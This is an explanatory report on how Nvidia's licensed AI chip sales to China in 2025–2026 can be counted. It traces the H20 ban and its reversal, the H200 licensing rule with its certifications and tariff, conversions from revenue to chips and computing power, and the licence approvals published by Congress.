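# Counting Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China, 2025–2026

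## What has to be counted, and at which points can it be seen?

Nvidia, the American company that sells the most AI chips, may sell its more powerful chips to China only under an export licence, which is the US government's permission to send a stated quantity of a controlled product to a named buyer. Developers link thousands of these chips together to train and run AI models. In 2025 the US government barred Nvidia's H20 chip from China and then allowed it again. In January 2026 it opened licensed sales of the much faster H200, while the Chinese government held back many of the purchases. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. Counts of how many chips got through in the meantime differ because people have counted at different points on the route and in different units.

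In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, lists the stated aims as keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. Officials worry especially about "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting commercial technology to military use. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing chips that fell just below them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, extended the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. Some critics of the policy argue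 that open sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, and that controls push China to build its own chips faster.

McGuire argues for the controls on the grounds that computing power is the one ingredient of AI that China is clearly short of. The amount used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and Chinese factories have not kept up. Estimating what a Chinese developer could train next year therefore requires knowing what hardware it will have, and imports can change that much faster than a new factory can. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would bring China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 at 21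 to 49 times with no exports and no smuggling, and at 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales. Both pieces oppose the sales, and reported deliveries have been nowhere near three million, but the estimates show that the effect of the sales depends heavily on how many chips China receives.

The stock that such a wave would add to is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, called its title question unanswered and approached it in two ways, first adding up every chip China had procured and then working backwards from what Chinese models need. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of dated summaries from a research group that tracks computing hardware, put China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10% in October 2026, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that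 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least in rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused.

### The route of a licensed chip

Each H200 licensed for sale to China crosses the US customs border twice, which is useful for counting. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened H200 sales, covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore enter the United States first, where the importer pays a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. A laboratory in the United States tests them before they go back to Asia.

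| Stage | Who holds the record | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The exporter and BIS | Nothing, short of a leak |
| Licence | BIS and the exporter | Press reports and company remarks |
| Inspection in the United States | The laboratory, the exporter and BIS | Nothing, short of a leak |
| Shipment | The exporter, carriers and US customs | Trade statistics in very broad categories |
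| Booked revenue | Nvidia | A dollar figure, if Nvidia gives one, some weeks after the quarter ends |
| Arrival in Hong Kong | Warehouses, carriers and Hong Kong customs | Press reports and broad trade statistics |
| Chinese import approval | Chinese authorities and the companies that ask | Press reports, mostly from unnamed people |
| Mainland delivery | Buyers and Chinese customs | Press reports, mostly from unnamed people |
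| Installation | Data-centre operators | Researchers' incomplete lists of large clusters |

License applications give BIS detailed information about the early stages. An applicant must state how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers, give the chip's specifications, describe the buyer's security, and list certain customers who will use the chips remotely. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy. The rule does not require BIS to publish any of this information.

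The laboratory confirms that a chip's speed, memory and bandwidth do not exceed what the application declared, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS before the goods leave. Every shipment needs this review, but the laboratory may test a sample from a batch. The certificate is evidence of what kind of chip is being shipped, but poor evidence of how many. A licence is also weak evidence of quantity, because it only sets a maximum. Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but the approvals alone did not show whether any of them had received chips.

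Customs officers see the actual goods, but the published statistics don't separate AI chips from other products. According to World Trade Atlas, a website that charts trade data, the international product codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and PCs. Epoch AI still makes use of customs records, combining them with production data to estimate which countries the world's AI chips end up in. This gives a modelled estimate of each country's share, not a count of licensed H200s.

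Booked revenue is the only stage at which the party that holds the record also discloses its contents to the public. On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the chip generation that includes the H20, H100 and H200) to China in the quarter that ended 23 days earlier, on 25 October. This is strong evidence of a sale, but it doesn't show where the chips are. In the same month, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. A chip can therefore be licensed, tested and booked as revenue while it sits unused in a warehouse.

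Once chips pass Hong Kong, the official records are held by Chinese agencies and companies, and outsiders depend on what people tell reporters. Installation is a little easier to see, since large data centres are hard to hide completely. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted the world's AI clusters using Epoch AI's data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The chart appeared in February 2026, but its latest Chinese figure was for July 2025. The Federal Reserve's staff left out planned clusters in China because they had so little information on them.

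### Chips, dollars and computing power

Nvidia reports its China sales in dollars, and most press reports give a number of chips, but what a developer can train depends on computing power. Converting any of these measures to another requires an assumption.

Converting revenue into a number of chips requires an assumed price. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's chip sales database, uses $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20 in 2025 and $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200. The ranges are wide partly because some of the revenue pays for the server around the chips; by one estimate, a complete eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than its chips alone. Epoch AI could check the method once, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed worldwide totals, excluding China, through October 2025. Huang's figures were 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell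 generation. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Those errors are reasonable for a global total, but a single quarter of sales to China is harder to estimate because the label "Hopper" does not separate H20s from H200s and the tariff may have changed the price.

Getting from chips to computing power takes the specifications. The figures for the H200 and the H100 come from Nvidia's product page and Nvidia's datasheet, for the standard server version of each chip. Nvidia's H20 datasheet is harder to find: a would-be buyer on the company's developer forum, 12150073, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, asked for one and got the advice to contact the sales team. The H20 column therefore uses the official figures as relayed by Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, a hardware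 news article. (The 28% in its title comes from a single synthetic test.)

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, dense 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

"16-bit" is the precision of the numbers in the calculation. "Dense" means the chip runs without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips calculations where enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 for both the H100 and the H200, which they reach only with sparsity. Their dense speed is half that, 989, which SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives for the H100 and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives for the H200. Comparing the advertised 1,979 with the H20's 148 makes the gap look twice as large as it is. IFP also gives 1,979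 for the H200, correctly, as its dense speed with 8-bit numbers. The H20's dense 8-bit speed is 296, so the ratio between the two chips is the same as at 16-bit.

An H100-equivalent expresses any chip as the number of H100s with the same computing speed. For two shipments of equal size:

- 100,000 H20s × (148 ÷ 989) ≈ 15,000 H100-equivalents
- 100,000 H200s × (989 ÷ 989) = 100,000 H100-equivalents

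An H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as an H20, so a report of "100,000 Nvidia chips" is ambiguous unless it names the model. Matching the computing power of 100,000 H200s would take about 670,000 H20s. Dollar totals are less ambiguous because the H200 costs more. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, a billion dollars buys 77,000 to 100,000 H20s, equivalent to roughly 12,000 to 15,000 H100s, or 33,000 to 45,000 H200s, each equivalent to one H100. The same spending therefore still buys two to four times as much computing power in H200s as in H20s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

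The unit is based on rated speed, which can overstate a chip's actual performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a rated speed close to the H100's, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed 60% as well. The H20 and H200 are from the same Nvidia generation and share a design and software, so comparing them by rated speed is more reliable.

Computing speed is a better basis for comparing chips in training than in running models. In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once and uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, so computing speed is usually the limit. A chip running a model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. With a 70-gigabyte model serving one user from one chip, memory bandwidth alone limits the H20 to about 57 tokens a second, the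 H200 to 69 and the H100 to 48. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing speed, but its limit here is only 1.2 times as high, and the H20, which was cut down to satisfy export rules, has a higher limit than the H100.

That is the H20's best case. Computing speed limits how fast a chip reads the user's prompt, and a busy service processes many users' requests together, so each read from memory supports more calculations. The H200's larger memory also lets it handle more requests at once. For real workloads, the H200's advantage will usually be between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold, so H100-equivalents will understate what a shipment of H20s can do for a company that mainly serves users. Epoch AI released an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to address this problem by also accounting for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold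 in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

### Licensed and covert influxes

China's stock of advanced chips can rise through a licensed influx, meaning sales that Washington has authorised, or a covert one, meaning smuggling or false declarations. The chips may be identical in both cases. IFP notes that federal prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100s and H200s.

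Licensed sales produce documents before any chips ship, and most of those documents are held by parties with little reason to falsify them. In covert sales, there is no application, licence or inspection. The first sale may look ordinary, because a server goes to a firm in a third country and the seller records the revenue as a sale to that firm. Once someone redirects the goods, those records no longer show where they are. Epoch AI draws its evidence of such smuggling mainly from public indictments and journalism, and so from cases that were detected. Its estimates cover chips and servers that physically entered China and exclude chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent.

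Licensed and unlicensed chips can both end up in mainland data centres, and an observer who finds H200s there cannot tell from the hardware which way they came. A Blackwell chip would be easier to identify as unlicensed, because the 2026 rule opened case-by-case review only for chips up to about the H200's class, and President Trump had already refused to allow Blackwell exports to China.

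## What did the 2025 ban on the H20 and its reversal reveal about volumes?

Before April 2025, Nvidia needed no licence to sell the H20 in China, and its accounts did not break down sales by chip, so outsiders had to estimate how many it sold. The US government imposed a licence requirement that month, and seven weeks later Nvidia published its H20 sales to the nearest $100 million. The government allowed sales to resume in August. By late October, Nvidia had sold about $50 million worth under the new licences, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the ten weeks before the ban.

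### From the ban to the first licences

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was there, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, for the quarter to 27 July. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast chips pass data to one another) or a combination of the two. Nvidia had cut the H20's computing speed to meet the 2023 limits but left its bandwidth high, and the April requirement targeted that bandwidth.

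The restriction on the H20 was formally a licence requirement, but Nvidia had no licence until August, so it worked as a ban for about four months.

Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reported that the administration assured Nvidia in July that H20 shipments could resume, three months after halting them. Gordon (2025), in the Fortune article *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*, tied the change to a truce in the trade war with China. Nvidia still needed licences before it could ship anything.

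The licences came in August, with an unusual condition. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the sales, according to a later Newsweek report, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Cameron places the reversal after this agreement. The licences did come after it, but they had been promised a few weeks earlier. They allowed Nvidia to ship certain H20 products to certain customers based in China, but it had not shipped any under them when it filed its quarterly report on 27 August.

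### Nvidia's figures, quarter by quarter

Nvidia's financial year starts in late January, so its quarters end in late April, July, October and January. It calls the quarter to October 2025 the third quarter of "fiscal 2026". The table below lists its H20 disclosures in order. The last two columns convert the dollar amounts using Epoch AI's 2025 prices for the H20 and a rate of 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip.

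| What the figure covers | Disclosed | Dollars | H20 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales from 27 January until the ban | 28 May | $4.6 billion | 350,000–460,000 | 53,000–69,000 |
| Further H20 sales blocked by 27 April | 28 May | $2.5 billion | 190,000–250,000 | 29,000–38,000 |
| Sales Nvidia expected to lose in the quarter to July | 28 May | about $8.0 billion | 620,000–800,000 | 92,000–120,000 |
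| Actual H20 sales to China in the quarter to July | 27 August | none | 0 | 0 |
| H20 sales to one customer outside China in the same quarter | 27 August | about $650 million | 50,000–65,000 | 7,500–9,800 |
| H20 sales Nvidia thought possible in the quarter to October | 27 August | $2–5 billion | 150,000–500,000 | 23,000–75,000 |
| Actual H20 sales in the quarter to October | 19 November | about $50 million | 3,800–5,000 | 580–750 |

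The first three rows come from the results Nvidia (2025) released on 28 May. Completed and blocked sales total $7.1 billion for the quarter to April, close to the $8.0 billion Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter. Before the ban, legal H20 sales were therefore heading for roughly 550,000 to 800,000 chips a quarter, or 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia described the H20 as designed primarily for China, so it seems safe to treat nearly all of this as Chinese demand.

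Multiplying the quarterly figure by four to estimate annual demand is less safe. Up to 8 April, Nvidia had sold about $64 million of H20s a day. Selling another $2.5 billion in the remaining 19 days of the quarter would have meant about $130 million a day, twice the earlier pace. Deliveries may bunch towards the end of a quarter, or Chinese buyers may have been stocking up because they expected a ban. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, but if buyers were stocking up, normal demand was lower than the table suggests.

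The actual sales figures agree with one another. In August, Nvidia attributed a dip in its computing revenue to a $4.0 billion quarterly fall in H20 sales. Subtracting the $650 million sold outside China from the previous quarter's $4.6 billion gives $3.95 billion. Both numbers come from Nvidia, so the match shows only that its reporting is consistent.

Nvidia also took a charge of $4.538 billion in the quarter to April for H20s in stock that it no longer expected to sell and supplies that it had committed to buy. The charge is hard to convert into a number of chips, because companies value their stock at what it cost them, not at what customers would have paid.

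When Nvidia sold $650 million of H20s outside China, it reversed $180 million of the $4.5 billion charge. If $180 million was the full cost of those chips, their cost was about 28% of their price, and everything the charge covered might have sold for about $16 billion. This estimate is too uncertain to use as a count, because Nvidia may have written off only part of the chips' cost, the buyer may have paid an unusual price, and some of the purchase commitments may have been for parts that never became H20s. Still, the charge suggests that Nvidia had prepared for far more than one quarter of sales.

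### Why the ban made sales visible

Nvidia does not normally report revenue in this much detail. Its quarterly table splits the data-centre business into computing and networking, and H20s, H200s and Blackwell systems all fall under computing. If the H20 had stayed legal and sold steadily, Nvidia might not have reported its sales separately.

Nvidia had a strong reason to name the H20 and quantify its loss from the ban. US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, and the H20 easily qualified. It had brought in about 10% of Nvidia's $44.1 billion revenue in the quarter to April, even though the ban stopped sales before the quarter ended. The charge for the loss also reduced Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to 61.0%. Without the charge, it would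 have been 71.3%. If Nvidia hadn't explained the difference, investors might have concluded that the whole business was becoming less profitable.

The charge was so large partly because Nvidia made the H20 for China alone. When the government blocks sales of such a chip, much of the stock loses its value at once, and accounting rules require the company to write it down. If the H20 had had buyers all over the world, the charge would have been smaller because Nvidia could have sold the stock elsewhere. Nvidia did sell some H20s to one buyer outside China, so "H20 sales" and "sales to China" are not always the same thing.

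These figures are good evidence, but they came late. Nvidia sold some of the H20s in late January and didn't disclose the total until 28 May, four months later. For the quarter to October, it disclosed the figure 24 days after the quarter ended, which was up to 16 weeks after a given sale. The largest legal flow in the episode needed no licence and was the least visible while it was happening, since the public learned its size only after it had stopped.

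The $2.5 billion and $8.0 billion estimates deserve a little more caution than the $4.6 billion and the charge, which are entries in the accounts of a company that investors can sue for misleading them. The estimates describe sales that never took place, so nobody can check them against deliveries. Huang had long argued against the export controls, as Gordon notes, and a large loss helped his case. Still, there is no sign that Nvidia inflated the estimates, and the $8.0 billion fits well with the previous quarter.

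The regional revenue in Nvidia's reports is a poor guide to its H20 sales to China. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China but still booked $2.8 billion from customers with a Chinese billing address. Nvidia also sells other products, such as graphics cards for games, and the company billed may be buying for someone in another country. Revenue from customers billed in Singapore was $10.1 billion that quarter, but Nvidia said it almost always shipped the goods elsewhere. More than 99% of the revenue billed there for export-controlled data-centre computing products came from orders by US-based customers.

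Nvidia then changed how it assigned customers to regions. Up to July it used the billing address, but its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 26 October used the location of the customer's headquarters. By billing address, 51% of its revenue in the first half of the financial year came from outside the United States. The percentages in the October report imply that the share by headquarters for the same six months was about 36%. Both figures cover the same sales, so the gap comes entirely from the change in method. Anyone who used regional revenue to count exports across that change would have wrongly inferred a sharp drop.

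### What the 15% share could have shown

The revenue share might have given the public a second, independent source on Nvidia's sales. The US government would also have known how much Nvidia was selling, because the payments would have depended on sales. Dividing a payment by 0.15 would have given the revenue. For example, a payment of $750 million for a quarter would have meant $5 billion in H20 sales, or 385,000 to 500,000 chips at Epoch AI's prices.

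To work out Nvidia's sales from the payments, the public would have needed to see Nvidia's payments separately from AMD's and know whether the 15% applied to the chips alone or to complete servers. A published rule could have settled these points, but in August Nvidia reported only that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, and that the government had not published a regulation to codify it.

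Three months later there was still no regulation, and the expectation had become vaguer. Nvidia now wrote of "15% or more", and referred to licensed sales of its products in general rather than H20s. Sales are hard to work out from a percentage that may be higher than stated. If the true rate were 20%, dividing the amount paid by 0.15 would overstate sales by a third.

It is unclear whether Nvidia paid anything. In August it had no sales to pay on. In November it disclosed the $50 million of sales and the government's expectation together, but did not mention a payment. At 15%, the payment would have been about $7.5 million in a quarter when Nvidia's revenue was $57.0 billion, so outsiders would have had little chance of finding it in the accounts unless the company or the government announced it.

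The legal basis of the 15% revenue share was doubtful, which may help explain why it stayed informal. The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge under that clause, as applied to exports, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the harbour. A flat percentage of revenue looks similar. But an H20 that went straight from Taiwan to China might not count as exported from a state.

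A second obstacle, whatever the route, is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system, prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The government could answer that the 15% was a voluntary agreement about revenue and had nothing to do with processing an application, but that answer is rather weak if the company can't get a licence without agreeing. Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue, but it wanted the licences and had little reason to challenge the deal that came with them.

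Nvidia warned its investors that a request for a share of the revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors who were not subject to such arrangements. The best-known political objection came from Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who argued, as Cameron recalls, that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

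The later arrangement for the H200, a 25% tariff on chips entering the United States, is separate from the one for the H20. Huang testified to Congress in December 2026 that he had proposed 15% after President Trump asked for 50%. He was describing the H200 negotiations, so his account is not evidence that Nvidia paid 15% on the H20.

### Expected and actual sales after the reversal

In the summer of 2025 it was reasonable to expect sales to recover. In a July headline, Becher described Nvidia and AMD as cleared to resume sales. On the 27 August earnings call Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said H20 revenue could be $2 billion to $5 billion in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased. Huang spoke of a $50 billion opportunity in China that year.

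These statements were qualified. Huang's $50 billion was the size of the market that Nvidia could address "with competitive products", not a forecast for the H20, and he hoped to sell a version of the newer Blackwell chip there. In his December 2026 testimony he put the Chinese market that Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year, which doesn't help in counting deliveries either. Kress attached a condition to her range, and Nvidia left the H20 out of its official revenue forecast of $54 billion. Gordon warned that Nvidia might take some time to benefit from the deal, and reported that Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying.

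On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 19 November, Kress reported H20 sales of about $50 million, just 2.5% of the low end of her August range of $2 billion to $5 billion. Those sales provided the computing power of fewer than 800 H100s, while the pre-ban trade would have delivered the equivalent of around 100,000 in a quarter.

Kress said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, without saying how much each had contributed. A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation, since Nvidia had written off billions of dollars' worth of H20 stock and supplies in the spring and had sold only part of it elsewhere. Time may have played some role, because the licences arrived in August and the quarter ended on 26 October, but Kress described a lack of orders rather than a backlog of deliveries. She also told investors that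 Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

The licences may also have been narrow. Nvidia described them as covering "certain" products and "certain" customers without giving quantities or names, so there is no way to calculate what share of the permitted chips it sold. The $50 million in sales could have used up much or little of the allowance, although Kress had thought $5 billion possible, which suggests the allowance was large.

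Permission to sell was a poor predictor of sales volume in this case. An analyst who took the August licences to mean that sales would return to their earlier level of about $7 billion a quarter would have overestimated them by a factor of about 140. The ban was a much better predictor. Legal H20 sales to China stopped after 9 April, and Nvidia reported none for the whole of the next quarter. The ban was more predictive because Washington could end legal sales by itself, but restarting them also required willing buyers and a Chinese government that did not stand in their way.

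## What do the H200 licences require, and how many chips do they cover?

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," he wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax. The offer also covered AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Nvidia had told investors that it was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

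The announcement did not change the export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumed it would deny any application to send such chips to China. Nvidia nevertheless applied on 19 December to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, the company behind WeChat, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an article by an automated reporter. BIS issued its new rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later.

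In February, Commerce Department official David Peters told a House hearing that the department had not yet approved any H200 sales, according to 3DTested's *A U.S. Commerce official told a House hearing*, which relays a Bloomberg report. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD. If Peters was right, BIS approved all the H200s in that total within about fourteen weeks.

### What the exporter has to certify

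The January rule moves an application from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip is below two performance limits and the exporter supplies a list of certifications. A presumption of denial means that officials refuse an application unless there is an unusual reason to grant it. In case-by-case review, they weigh each application and may still refuse it.

The main limit is on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's dense computing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip's TPP must be below 21,000. The H200's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,307 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. The second limit is on memory bandwidth and is set at 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 has 4.8 and the MI325X has 6.0, so AMD's chip is much closer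 to both limits than Nvidia's.

BIS also capped exports to China by tying them to American sales of the same product. The binding text of the rule compares two totals:

**TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States**

The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. The rule's introduction describes the cap more simply, as half the number of units shipped. For a single model, the two versions set the same limit because every chip has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China.

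Because the cap depends on all American sales to date, it was already large when the rule took effect, and it will hardly grow once American customers have moved on to newer chips. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. The rule also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Nvidia therefore could not use the rule to sell a new equivalent of the H20.

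Nvidia does not publish American sales by model, so outsiders can't calculate the H200 cap, but they can estimate a rough ceiling for it. Huang's figure of 4 million Hopper chips outside China through October 2025 includes H100s and chips for other countries. Even if all of them had been H200s in American data centres, the cap would have been 2 million.

The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It must certify that the chips are not for military use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers.

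That screening matters because a data centre can rent its chips to remote users. The exporter must give BIS a list of these users that covers China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give military users access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. It also needs BIS's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers the model learns in training) to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate", but much of the information about remote users has to come from the buyer.

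The favourable policy applies only to users located in China or Macau. If Tencent wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the application would still face a presumption of denial because Tencent is headquartered in China. Requests to transfer chips between companies inside China face the same presumption, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), so a licensed buyer can't simply sell surplus H200s to another company there.

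### How an inspection leads to a tariff

The laboratory has to test the chips "in the customs territory of the United States". This rules out testing in a US foreign-trade zone, where companies can handle foreign goods without paying duty because the zones count as outside the customs territory. Companies therefore have to import foreign-made chips and pay the 25% duty before the inspection, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

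The government raised the tariff when BIS changed its licensing policy, and used the same performance thresholds for both, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Under American law, the government ordinarily refunds most of the duty on goods that a company imports and then re-exports, so the tariff brings in the promised money only if the government withholds that refund.

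The legal objections to the 15% share of H20 revenue are weaker against a tariff. Congress may tax imports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds. The duty is not obviously a fee for a licence application, because the importer pays it to customs, not BIS. A company could still argue that the tariff is effectively an export tax, because the government requires the chips to enter the country only to be exported again. That argument isn't frivolous, but the companies best placed to make it want the licences and may be reluctant to sue.

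The tariff may also raise less than a revenue share at the same rate, because customs charges 25% of the value the importer declares rather than of the price the Chinese customer pays. If an importer declared a chip at $16,000 and Nvidia sold it for $25,000, the duty would be $4,000, or 16% of the sale. The importer owes the duty when the chip enters the United States, even if no Chinese customer takes delivery. Duty receipts would therefore be evidence of chips on their way to China, but wouldn't show that any had arrived.

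### Which records the conditions create

The rule generates a lot of paperwork, and almost all of it is confidential.

| Condition | Record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Specifications in the application | Exporter and government reviewers |
| No harm to American supply | Data on orders, delivery times and factory capacity | Exporter and government reviewers |
| 50% cap | Number of units shipped to American customers | Exporter and government reviewers |
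| Buyer checks | Descriptions of security and customer screening | Buyer, exporter and government reviewers |
| Limits on remote access | List of intended remote users | Buyer, exporter and government reviewers |
| Testing in the United States | Laboratory's certificate | Laboratory, exporter and BIS |
| Entry into customs territory | Import declaration, with quantity, value and duty | Importer and US customs |
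| Export | Electronic export filing | Exporter, US customs and BIS |

The "government reviewers" are BIS and officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The import declaration and the export filing are the best of these records for counting, because companies file them when goods move. Most of the others go to BIS before shipment. An exporter may get its licence if it promises to supply the certifications later, as long as BIS receives them before the chips leave.

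The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to withhold information from licence applications unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The Act also exempts this information from freedom-of-information requests. The restriction protects companies' commercial secrets, such as who their customers are and how much those customers buy.

Commerce must give the information to the chair or senior minority member of the appropriate congressional committee on request. Two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, used this power to demand records on the chip sales, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. Members can publish the records only if the committee decides that keeping them secret would be against the national interest.

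### What the House committee published

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 19 November 2026 to release the documents, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published them that afternoon. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Act.

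The main document is a BIS summary of 11 May 2026, which covers December 2025 to May 2026. In that period, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%, across 21 licence applications. Most early news stories gave totals for only four buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) also separated Nvidia's chips from AMD's.

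| Buyer | Nvidia | AMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Subtotal | 272,000 | 300,000 | 572,000 |
| Remaining approvals | unknown split | unknown split | 307,868 |
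| All approvals | 272,000–579,868 | 300,000–607,868 | 879,868 |

The figures for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD match the committee's own totals. Those for ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), DiDi (a ride-hailing company) and Kuaishou (a video app) depend on EconoTimes' reading of the tables. If that reading is right, ByteDance received approval for as many chips as Tencent. At least a third of the approved chips were AMD's, so treating 879,868 as the number of licensed H200s overestimates Nvidia's share by at least half.

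The records are consistent with the earlier Reuters report of ten approved H200 buyers. EconoTimes names five buyers of Nvidia chips. If five more shared all the remaining approvals, each would have about 62,000 chips, which is plausible given that the largest buyers got 75,000. A list of H200 buyers would leave out DiDi and Kuaishou, which appear only as AMD customers, and the AMD chips approved for Tencent and ByteDance. The number of approved firms is a poor guide to the number of approved chips, because one firm could have 4,000 and another 150,000.

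Seven of the nine quantities in the table are exactly 75,000. The January rule contains no such limit, so BIS probably set its own cap on how many chips each exporter could sell to each buyer. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026), a report by the Turkish state news agency, lists requests of 948,950 chips for Alibaba and its affiliates, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. BIS approved the two smaller requests in full and cut Alibaba's to 75,000, which gives some support to the idea of a cap.

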